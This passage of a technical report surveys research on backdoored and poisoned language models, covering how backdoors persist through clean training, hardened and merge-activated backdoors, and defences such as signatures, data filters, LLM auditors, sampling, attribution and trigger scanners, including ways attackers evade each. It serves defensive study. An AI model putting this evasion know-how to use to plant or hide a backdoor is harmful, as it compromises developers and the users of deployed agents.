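Zhan and colleagues studied a case similar to the support company's, in which a developer unknowingly builds an agent on a backdoored model. The model was meant to fix software, and the backdoor made it upload a file of credentials when the code contained a certain comment. The developer fine-tuned it on 5,000 clean records of similar work, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. The team also tested a hardened version, which the attacker had trained further before release so that the backdoor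 would survive.

| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened version at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning weakened it little further. Zhan and colleagues don't establish why, but a plausible explanation is that the model never uploads the file without the trigger, so it never loses a reward for doing so. In one test with a different trigger position, the 30-billion-parameter model's upload rate rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning, though with 100 trials in each test, that could be chance.

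The hardening made the backdoor stronger and reduced its conflict with clean training. The attacker needed access only to similar tasks, not to the developer's data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, which Zhan and colleagues discuss, likewise chooses the trigger so that clean training will not work against it. A defender therefore can't assume that a backdoor built to last will decay at the rate measured for ordinary ones.

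But planting the backdoor reduced the number of test problems the 30-billion-parameter model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. Further training didn't restore its performance, so few developers would choose such a model.

Boisvert and colleagues found much less decay in their backdoored base models. On τ-Bench, they used clean sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, but only 70 in each came from the benchmark. The rest were general examples of tool use, so training on them may have barely changed the weights behind the backdoor. That can't fully explain the result, because on WebArena the team used a clean version of the data it had poisoned. The very high poison rates used to train these models probably also made the backdoors strong.

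### When clean training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues measured how backdoors decay in several settings. When they continued to pretrain a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, its tendency to switch to German declined slowly and roughly logarithmically, much as the toy model predicts. They had mixed in the poison in three ways, each of which produced a success rate near 100%. The three backdoors decayed at different speeds, so an attack's initial success rate does not reliably indicate how long it will last.

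In another run, clean pretraining quickly stopped the model from responding to near-misses of the trigger, but its response to the exact trigger faded slowly. This makes the backdoor harder to find for a time, because a tester who guesses almost the right phrase no longer activates it.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples and then on clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Clean data gives little protection when poisoned examples are scattered among the clean ones, because they keep reinforcing the backdoor while the clean examples weaken it.

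If the support company deletes the poisoned tickets and continues its monthly retraining from last month's checkpoint, the backdoor should fade, though 100,000 examples is two and a half times the size of the company's original archive.

Far fewer examples are enough to weaken a backdoor if they contradict the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, even though none contained the trigger. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 such examples brought the rate almost to zero. A defender who can guess what a backdoor does may therefore be able to weaken it without knowing the trigger. Souly and colleagues caution that the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo probably occupied relatively few weights,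 because the tuning service likely used a method such as LoRA.

The clearest case of further training completely removing a backdoor comes from Google DeepMind. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, to insert a fixed encryption key into the code it wrote when it received a particular request. An attacker who knew the key could read the encrypted data. After clean fine-tuning on other coding problems, the model reproduced no part of the key.

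A model can easily lose an exact string of up to 100 random characters, and a single wrong character would spoil the attack. But the key's perplexity rose from close to 1, in the models that had learned it best, to over 1,000, which means that the key had become very unlikely rather than just slipping to the model's second choice.

Lin and colleagues suggest that their result differs from *Sleeper Agents* because their backdoor was unlike the clean data, while the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor resembled the safety training data. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, in which clean data was most effective at removing a backdoor when it resembled the planted behaviour. Lin and colleagues' trigger was an ordinary-looking Python request, so thousands of updates on other Python requests may well have overwritten it. They also mention the exactness of the planted output, which seems the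 better explanation.

### Pruning, unlearning and averaging

A company that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data. The theory is that a backdoor is likely to use those neurons. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pruned image and speech models and then fine-tuned them on clean data. In their best case, the attack success rate fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.4%. They found that neither step was enough by itself against a sophisticated attacker.

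Pruning should work well against attacks like Zeng and colleagues' edit, which rewrote a few neurons chosen because they were dormant. But a backdoor that a language model learned from data may use neurons that the model also needs for ordinary tasks, so deleting them would damage it. Li and colleagues tested defences under the same conditions and found that those built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

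Unlearning trains the model to behave normally when the trigger is present, so the defender usually needs to know the trigger. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on tool-using agents built from Qwen3-8B to test a method for cases where the trigger is unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

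Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived intact or weakened, and in some cases the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's planted behaviour. After the unlearning step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In the more reliable version, which trained the model simply to complete the user's task, performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

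This is a good result for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, but five of the 40 runs still left a usable backdoor. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, the full procedure cleared 19 of 21. One treated model behaved normally, but its internal activity still contained traces of the original trigger. Huang and colleagues didn't test backdoors that an attacker had hardened.

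Averaging the suspect model with others built on the same base dilutes the backdoor, as it does with adapters. In the toy model, averaging with one clean model halves v from 10 to 5. If u stays at −7, success falls from 95% to 12%. An attacker who expects averaging can plant a stronger backdoor to compensate.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) presents an attack designed to activate when someone merges models. Its success rate stayed above 87.5% when two or three models were averaged with equal weights, though merging more models dilutes the attack. For image models, *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) found that averaging a backdoored model with a clean model for the same task only partly weakened the backdoor.

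Averaging also dilutes what the suspect model learned legitimately. If the support company averages its model with one that has never seen a ticket, it halves the weight changes that made the model good at support. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) shows this risk in a more selective merging method. When the researchers deliberately swapped the clean and backdoor examples that guide the method, accuracy on clean data fell to 0% and attack success rose to 100%. The method removes whichever ability the examples mark for removal, so it depends on the defender sorting them correctly.

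### When to start again

A backdoor is most likely to survive if the attacker made it strong, the clean data has little to do with the planted behaviour, and training is short. Reinforcement learning on tasks without the trigger does little to remove it. A backdoor is more likely to decay if the planted output is long and exact, or if the clean examples contradict the behaviour. Backdoors may survive better in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. Even after heavy decay, a success rate of 7% or 8% is dangerous in an agent that handles thousands of requests, because an attacker can keep trying.

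The support company could avoid relying on decay by training again from scratch. What this achieves depends on which parts it replaces:

- **New tickets, same doctored base.** The company inherits the backdoor again, and its clean tickets may or may not weaken it.
- **Trusted base, same archive.** The poisoned tickets plant the backdoor again.
- **Trusted base and trusted tickets.** The backdoor has no source left, provided the training code is clean too.

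The controls in Hu and colleagues' study support the last case. Models that went through the same training without poison never issued the attacker's command, even when the prompt contained the trigger.

The company would also have to leave its old model's replies out of the new training data. If the new model starts from the same kind of base model, training on those replies could pass on some of the poisoned model's behaviour through subliminal learning, even if the replies look harmless.

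Starting again is practical for a company that fine-tunes, since it repeats only its own part of the work. The company can easily replace a poisoned base model if another developer offers a comparable one, but the poisoned model's developer would have to repeat pretraining. In both cases, the new model is only as clean as the data and files used to make it, so the company has to establish that these are clean before it trains.

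## Checking data and files before training

Before a training job, the support company can confirm that nobody has altered its files, run automatic filters over the examples, and have a language model or a person read some of them. Each check assumes something about how the attacker behaved. If the model is poisoned anyway, another method can help trace its behaviour back to the data.

### What a signature proves

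A file's hash changes if a single character of the file changes, but an intruder who can edit the file can often also replace the hash stored next to it. A digital signature prevents this because the company computes it from the hash with a private key, and only the holder of that key can make a new one. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Suppose a data vendor delivers 5,000 dialogues and one of its staff has poisoned 60 of them:

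| Day | What happens | Signature check | Poisoned dialogues in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The company receives the file and signs it | Not yet run | 60 |
| Tuesday | An intruder adds 40 more | Fails | 100 |
| Wednesday | The company restores Monday's copy and trains on it | Passes | 60 |

If a company signs a file on Monday and checks the signature on Wednesday, the check shows that the file hasn't changed, but not that it was clean on Monday. Signing therefore detects tampering after the signature by an attacker who doesn't have the key. It doesn't detect poisoned text from a customer, labeller or vendor that was already in the archive.

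In joint guidance on AI data security, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommend signing data when it arrives, including data for fine-tuning and RLHF. Whoever later revises the data should sign the revision. The agencies also recommend a signed provenance database that people can add to but not edit, so that nobody can rewrite its history unnoticed. Before each training run, the company should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

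Hashes help against one of the two attacks on web data that the agencies describe. Some public datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change what the links lead to. Buying enough domains often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset it cost as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original item, a downloader will notice the change. In the other attack, someone edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that volunteers don't have time to reverse the edit before it is captured. By one analysis, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash of the snapshot doesn't help, because the bad text was already there when the hash was made.

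The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This offers limited protection, because a vendor that hasn't noticed the 60 dialogues could honestly sign the certificate.

Developers can sign finished models too. A signing tool typically hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. A valid signature from the original developer shows that nobody altered the files after signing. The company has to check whose signature it is, because an impostor can sign an altered model with their own key. It also has to sign its own checkpoint after fine-tuning, since the developer's signature no longer matches the files.

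### Filters for odd text

The simplest filters look for text that is badly written or hard to predict. They rely on the attacker being careless, and they work when that is the case. *Winter Soldier* (2025) made no attempt to hide its poisoned texts, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

An attacker can evade a filter that removes the least predictable text by having a language model write the poison. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for its poisoned responses and 14.1 for the clean ones, so such a filter would have removed clean examples first. Sun and colleagues' poisoned poems also had no odd trigger to detect.

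Another idea is to remove the examples on which the model has the highest loss, since poisoned examples tend to have high loss at first. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught a model to refuse. Removing the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as deleting half at random would. The paper attributes this to models learning to refuse more easily than they learn to write a full answer, so the loss on the poisoned examples is soon no longer unusually high.

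### Two methods from 2018

Two better-known filters use a model's internal activity instead of the text. Both involve first training a model on the suspect data, in the expectation that it will learn to represent poisoned examples differently from clean ones. They were designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following steps:

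1. Train a model on all the data.
2. For every example with a given label, record the model's internal representation R(x), a long list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average representation for that label.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by ((R(x) − average) · v)².
6. Remove the highest scorers, repeat for the other labels, and retrain from scratch.

If the poisoned examples share a strong feature that the clean ones lack, that feature creates much of the variation, so v points towards it and the poisoned examples score highest. Tran and colleagues tested this on small images, with 5,000 per label. With 250 poisoned images, the model misclassified about 90% of test images containing the trigger. After filtering and retraining, that error rate was often within one percentage point of a clean model's.

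They also proved when the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label's examples, D the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation, and σ² a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. Then the method can separate the groups if:

- D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The guarantee requires D to be about 11 times σ at a poison rate of 5%, and about 82 times σ for 90 poisoned tickets among 100,000. The method can succeed when D is smaller, but the guarantee weakens as the archive grows, because the number of examples the attacker needs hardly changes and the poison rate therefore falls.

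The filter also removes clean data by design. The defender guesses the largest number of poisoned examples a label could contain, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number from every label. With a guess of 250 and ten labels, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean if the attacker poisoned only one label.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find poisoned examples using the activity of the model's last hidden layer. A poisoned model may label both a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign "speed limit", but it reaches that label for different reasons, so its activity differs. For each label, the method compresses the recorded activity to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two clusters. In the paper's experiments, over 99% of the poisoned examples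 landed in a different cluster from the clean ones.

The clustering step always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them contains poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- **Size.** Clean data tends to split into two roughly equal halves, so a small cluster is suspicious.
- **Fit.** A standard score measures how well two clusters describe the data. A high score suggests poison.
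- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and has it classify those examples. If it mostly gives them one other label, such as "stop sign", they are probably poisoned.

The first two tests assume that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the examples with that label. Both 2018 methods also assume that the model represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones, which an attacker can try to prevent. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. For most pairs of image types, spectral signatures flagged 135 of the 800 images but none of the 100 poisoned ones.

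### The same idea on language-model data

Support tickets don't come with a small set of labels. If the company treated its whole archive as one group, the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect the subject or length of the tickets rather than the poison.

How well spectral signatures work also depends on their settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 28 configurations against nine attacks on models that describe computer code. In two thirds of the cases, the usual configuration was not the best. In one of these, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. No configuration was best against every attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack to tune for. They also found that the share of poison a filter removes only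 weakly predicts whether the attack still works after retraining.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, built a filter that needs no labels or clusters. For each example, it computes the gradient for the model's output layer and measures how evenly the resulting weight change spreads over 16 independent directions. With σ_j as the strength of the change in direction j:

- p_j = σ_j / (σ_1 + … + σ_16)
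- score = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_16 ln p_16) / ln 16

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and is 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from a poisoned example, which spreads the change over more directions. They tested the filter on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, including a writing style, and compared it with two filters that sort examples into clusters.

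| Filter | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples removed when nothing was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 3% on average |
| GraCeFul (clusters gradients) | 89–100% | 21% on average |
| CUBE (clusters internal representations) | 98–100% | 27% on average |

GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the company could screen 100,000 tickets in about an hour. If the archive held 90 poisoned tickets and the filter performed as well as it did in the tests, it would remove them along with nearly 3,000 clean ones. The company could accept that loss and delete all of these tickets without reading them. Either of the other filters might remove a fifth of the archive or more.

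However, every attack in these tests planted the same output, an invitation to click a malicious link, and the lowest poison rate was 1%. The team also tried to disguise the poison by adding ordinary sentences and part of the correct answer, and the filter still found all of it. They think this is because the link dominates the gradient. It's therefore unclear how well the filter would find a planted answer that resembles a normal one. The team also didn't test an attacker who writes examples specifically to get a low score.

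Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested other filters on much less conspicuous poison. In their attack, a contributor wants to steal other people's questions from the training data. The contributor submits ordinary questions and answers, plus examples in which the user asks for a question on some topic and the assistant supplies one. A model trained on these becomes more likely to repeat other contributors' questions. For one model, adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 clean ones raised the share of training questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%.

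Researchers ran three anomaly detectors on the questions, on the answers and on both together. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poison. The best combination overall found 38.8% of the poison, but 63% of what it flagged was clean.

A filter that catches part of the poison may only raise the attacker's costs slightly. If the attack needs a fixed number of examples to survive, then:

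- examples to plant = examples needed / (1 − share caught)

An attacker who needs 50 poisoned tickets to get past the filter has to submit 82 if it catches 38.8%, 500 if it catches 90%, and 5,000 if it catches 99%. A customer with a few accounts could submit 82 tickets but would struggle to submit 5,000 unnoticed. Partial filters are therefore more useful when combined with limits on how much each source can contribute.

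### Language models as reviewers

Unlike human staff, a language model can read every example in an archive. Draganov and colleagues first tested GPT-5.1-mini as a reviewer on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger. It caught all the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. A simple comparison of word frequencies also caught all the poisoned examples, with no false alarms, so detecting this kind of poison doesn't require an expensive reviewer.

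The same reviewer caught at most 1.2% of the team's own poison, which transmits a preference through harmless-looking answers, and at most 5.8% when the team told it how the attack worked and what the target was. It had wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so the company couldn't use flags at these rates to tell whether a dataset was poisoned. Spectral signatures and activation clustering didn't stop this attack either, but both methods look for a minority that differs from the rest, and here the whole dataset came from the biased teacher.

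Furukawa and Oprea used a model to check each example against five criteria, including safety and privacy. It flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. A request for a mathematics question breaks no rule, so little in any one poisoned example violated the criteria.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whole datasets and give each training job a risk score from 0 to 10. They used eight attacks whose examples pass content moderation when checked one at a time. In some, harmless text teaches the model being fine-tuned a cipher, and the harmful material appears only in encoded form. In another, only 1% of the examples are adversarial.

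The auditor detected 23.1% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 43.1% at a rate of 5%, when it could only read examples from the dataset. With all its tools, which included questioning the trained model, it detected 56.2% at the 1% rate. When the auditor could read examples and question the model, giving it other models' summaries of every part of the dataset raised detection from 20.3% to 43.7%, probably because it looked at only a few examples without them.

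The false positive rates come from 20 audits of each of five benign datasets, so 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, since benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4 at noticing a cipher or a repeated pattern. They may not do much better on poison like that of Draganov and colleagues, where a reviewer who knew the attack still found almost nothing to object to.

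### How much a random check finds

The company can also have a person read a random sample. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and the reviewer reads 1,000. Each poisoned example has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

That is the chance of reading a poisoned example, not of recognising it. If s is the share of the archive that the reviewer reads, k the number of poisoned examples, and q the chance that the reviewer recognises one, then:

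- chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q·s)^k

Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could distinguish only 4.45% of the poisoned code. The last row below uses that figure.

| Chance of recognising a poisoned example | Chance that a check of 1,000 finds one | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 2,951 |
| 50% | 39% | 5,903 |
| 10% | 10% | 29,513 |
| 4.45% | 4% | about 66,300 |

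The formula assumes that a reviewer recognizes each poisoned example independently of the others. If the attacker wrote all the examples in the same way, a reviewer who misses one will probably miss the others, so reading more examples won't help much.

A reviewer who finds one poisoned example may still miss the attack, because a single wrong reply among 1,000 looks like a labeller's mistake. Two with the same peculiarity might raise suspicion, but even a reviewer who recognises every poisoned example has only a 26% chance of finding two or more in the sample. A reviewer who finds one strange reply should therefore search the whole archive for similar ones.

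Knowing where the examples came from makes the same amount of reading more effective. Suppose the 100,000 examples come from 20 sources of equal size, and all the poison comes from one of them. If the company has good reason to trust 15 of the sources, the reviewer can read 200 examples from each of the other five. That is 4% of each source, and it raises the chance of reading a poisoned example from 63% to 98%. If the poison came from a trusted source, the chance falls to zero, so the company should still read a few examples from each of those 15.

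### Tracing a bad reply to its source

Training-data attribution starts from something the model has done and estimates which training examples contributed to it. Suppose the support model sends a customer a malicious link. Let q be that reply together with the message that led to it, and z a training example. As with the backdoor and clean gradients in the previous section, a positive product of their gradients, g_q and g_z, means that training on z makes q more likely. Adding up the products over saved checkpoints, with η_t as the size of the training steps around checkpoint t, gives an estimate:

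- influence of z on q ≈ Σ η_t (g_z · g_q)

The older method, influence functions, estimates what would have happened if training example z had been left out. It also accounts for the curvature of the loss around the final weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the exact calculation would involve a matrix with more than 10^19 entries, so people use approximations.

Even the simpler estimate takes a lot of computation and storage, because it needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint used. At two bytes per weight, one full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, and 100,000 of them would fill 1.6 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to 8,000 numbers reduces the total to 1.6 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. A company that trains only an adapter needs gradients for far fewer weights.

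Attribution is of little use before an incident because the company has no bad reply to trace. Tran and colleagues similarly noted that influence functions can help find poison that lowers a model's general accuracy but don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model gives normal answers on ordinary tests.

After an incident, the company can rank its examples by influence, read the top few hundred and look up where they came from. Some will be harmless tickets that resemble the customer's message. But if 60 of the top 100 came from one vendor, the company has a strong lead. It can remove everything from that vendor, retrain from a trusted base model, and resend the customer's message to see whether the link still appears.

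The company should remove suspect examples as a group. If an attacker planted 90 tickets and 50 would have been enough, deleting any single one leaves the backdoor intact, so a test that removes them one at a time could make each ticket look harmless. Attribution is also likely to be harder when the behaviour comes from faint patterns across thousands of examples, because no small group stands out. It requires the training data, the checkpoints and the customer's exact message, so the company has to decide to store them before anything goes wrong.

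## Looking for a backdoor in a trained model

The support company can't check the data behind a model it downloaded, and its filters may have missed some poisoned data in its own archive. It can still examine the finished model before any customer uses it. The methods it can use depend on what it has besides the model.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Search for the trigger | The weights, and usually a guess at the planted behaviour |
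| Extract memorised poison | The model's files |
| Compare with the base model | Both models' weights |
| Probe the internal activity | The weights, and an input that contains the trigger |
| Audit with an agent | A way to question the model, and preferably the fine-tuning data and the base model |

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Ordinary test inputs seldom contain the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears by chance in one ticket in ten million, a test on 10,000 real tickets has a 0.1% chance of including it, and even then the company would see only one odd reply.

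In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over four standard benchmarks, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of models fine-tuned without the poison. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10%, falling in models with backdoors that stop them refusing requests and rising in models with backdoors that make them speak negatively. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but a company would need a version of the suspect model fine-tuned without the poison to measure them, and harmless fine-tuning can also change benchmark scores.

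Safety tests can miss a backdoor in the same way. When Egler and colleagues tested the models they had attacked with a standard set of harmful requests, many seemed relatively safe. The full extent of the harm appeared only when the requests were written in the form the attack used, such as a cipher.

### Searching for the trigger

The best-known early search method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. Suppose an attacker has taught a classifier to label any picture with a small yellow square as a speed-limit sign. To turn an arbitrary picture into "speed limit", a tester needs to change only a few pixels, while any other label takes much larger changes. Neural Cleanse looks for a shortcut of this kind. For each label t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far each pixel of a picture x moves towards the pattern, from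 0 to 1:

- altered picture x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ
- quantity to minimise = average loss of f(x′) against label t + λ · (total size of m)

The first term falls as more of the altered pictures get label t, and the second keeps the mask small. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the slope of this quantity downhill, as training does. The tester then looks for a label with an unusually small mask. If the median mask covers 100 pixels, the median distance from that figure is 10, and one label needs only 12 pixels, then:

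- anomaly index = |12 − 100| / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.9

An index above 2 is suspicious.

This is much harder with text. Words can't be changed in small steps, so the slope gives only a rough hint about which word to try. A classifier has a short list of labels to test, whereas a language model's planted output could be any text. The number of possible triggers is also enormous. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 word-pieces, and even 32,000 gives about 3.4 × 10^22 sequences of five. Some ordinary words also push a clean model towards the target, so a search for text that produces hostile reviews will find "awful" well before a planted trigger.

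Hughes and colleagues tested what a defender can do with the model's weights and knowledge of which behaviour to look for, but without training data or a clean copy of the model. Three search methods that use gradients to choose replacement word-pieces never recovered a trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

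Trial and error did better. The team inserted each of about 24,000 word-pieces into about 150 prompts and ranked the word-pieces by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the team had put the trigger on the list of word-pieces to test. Testing single word-pieces also takes about 3.6 million replies per model, and testing every pair would take 24,000 times as many.

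A high score didn't prove poisoning either. In one safety classifier, 97% of random word-pieces flipped the verdict, and in a model with a weak backdoor, the real trigger ranked only 345th. The team could remove most of the false hits by measuring how sensitive the model's refusal signal was to small changes in the input and the weights together. Unlike most jailbreaks, planted triggers typically lowered this sensitivity by a fifth or more, apparently because they bypass the refusal mechanism.

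Triggers based on meaning are easier to find in one respect, because related phrases can also set them off. In a model trained to react to various phrases for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. But if the trigger is a conversation about a certain person, Hughes and colleagues say that a defender who doesn't already suspect a trigger involving that person won't find it by searching through word-pieces.

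### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to avoid searching all possible text. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce its own training examples and looks for the trigger in them. It needs no further training, no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks words. Poisoned models often write out whole poisoned examples.
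2. Group similar outputs and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Score pieces of those strings as possible triggers.
4. Put each of the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the replies change sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signals, and a lower score is more suspicious:

- score(x) = γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x)

A is how much the model draws on the candidate text x while processing the rest of the prompt. In the poisoned models, A was low for real triggers because the model processed them almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is how unpredictable the reply is, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed output. D is how likely the model's normal reply still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal.

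The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including two made by other people. Of these, 41 had a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner caught 36, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the scanner caught five. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most misses occurred because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten.

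The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and got lower detection rates than their developers had reported. The detection rate of their own scanner may also drop when other people test it on other backdoors.

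Part of a trigger can often set off the backdoor, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single word-piece of the five-piece trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that substitute words could set off the backdoors it studied. But Souly and colleagues' Llama model ignored most near-misses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

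The team also says that it mainly tested fixed triggers, and a trigger such as an angry tone or a topic has no fixed string for the scan to extract. The last step of the scan also depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. The team wrote one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that leaks customer data might need a third.

The first step fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on one of their own backdoored models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, and only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor. If someone has edited a model's neurons directly, as in the Microsoft study of dormant neurons, the model may have no poisoned examples to reproduce. The scanner also doesn't work on proprietary models, because it requires the model's files (The Hacker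 News, 2026).

### Comparing a model with its base

The support company usually knows which open model its checkpoint came from, so it can look at what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways to do this. The method that worked best subtracts the base model's weights from the checkpoint's, finds the directions in which the difference is strongest, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If someone planted a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

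In 11 of 12 set-ups, all based on the same 4-billion-parameter model, this method ranked a word that named the planted behaviour among its top ten. Petrowitsch and colleagues present this as a comparison of methods, not a detection rate, because they knew which word to look for. An auditor would not know the word and would have to spot it in lists that also reflect everything legitimate the model learned.

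They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A trigger-finding variant of the method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The ranking showed what the model had learned to recognize, so a tester would still have to check whether the phrase changed the model's behavior. A monitor built on similar weight differences stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in its developers' tests, with under 1% false positives, but a similar detector from Boisvert and colleagues flagged nearly every harmless task.

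Each approach has a known way around it. Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text work only if the backdoor leaves some trace there, and an attacker can train that trace away by penalising any departure from the base model on clean inputs. Methods that compare weights still work in that case, but they fail if the attacker reorders the model's hidden units, which doesn't change what the model computes. No method in the study worked against both techniques. However, reordering should make a large share of the weights differ from the base model's, and a company that expected only a light fine-tune could treat that as a warning.

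Hughes and colleagues found that hiding the trace can make a backdoor work much less often. With a similar penalty, backdoors that turned the model's tone negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. But the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from 39% to 9%.

Haselhorst and colleagues proposed a method that works even when the exact base model is unknown. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden one. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and measure how far their internal states h differ, summed over the layers:

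- score(x) = Σ |h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)|

A prompt scores high when the suspect model does something the copy hasn't learned. One test model produced villain quotes when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only directions, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the benign average, while near-misses scored 3.7. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will mostly see near-misses, so 3.7 is the more realistic figure.

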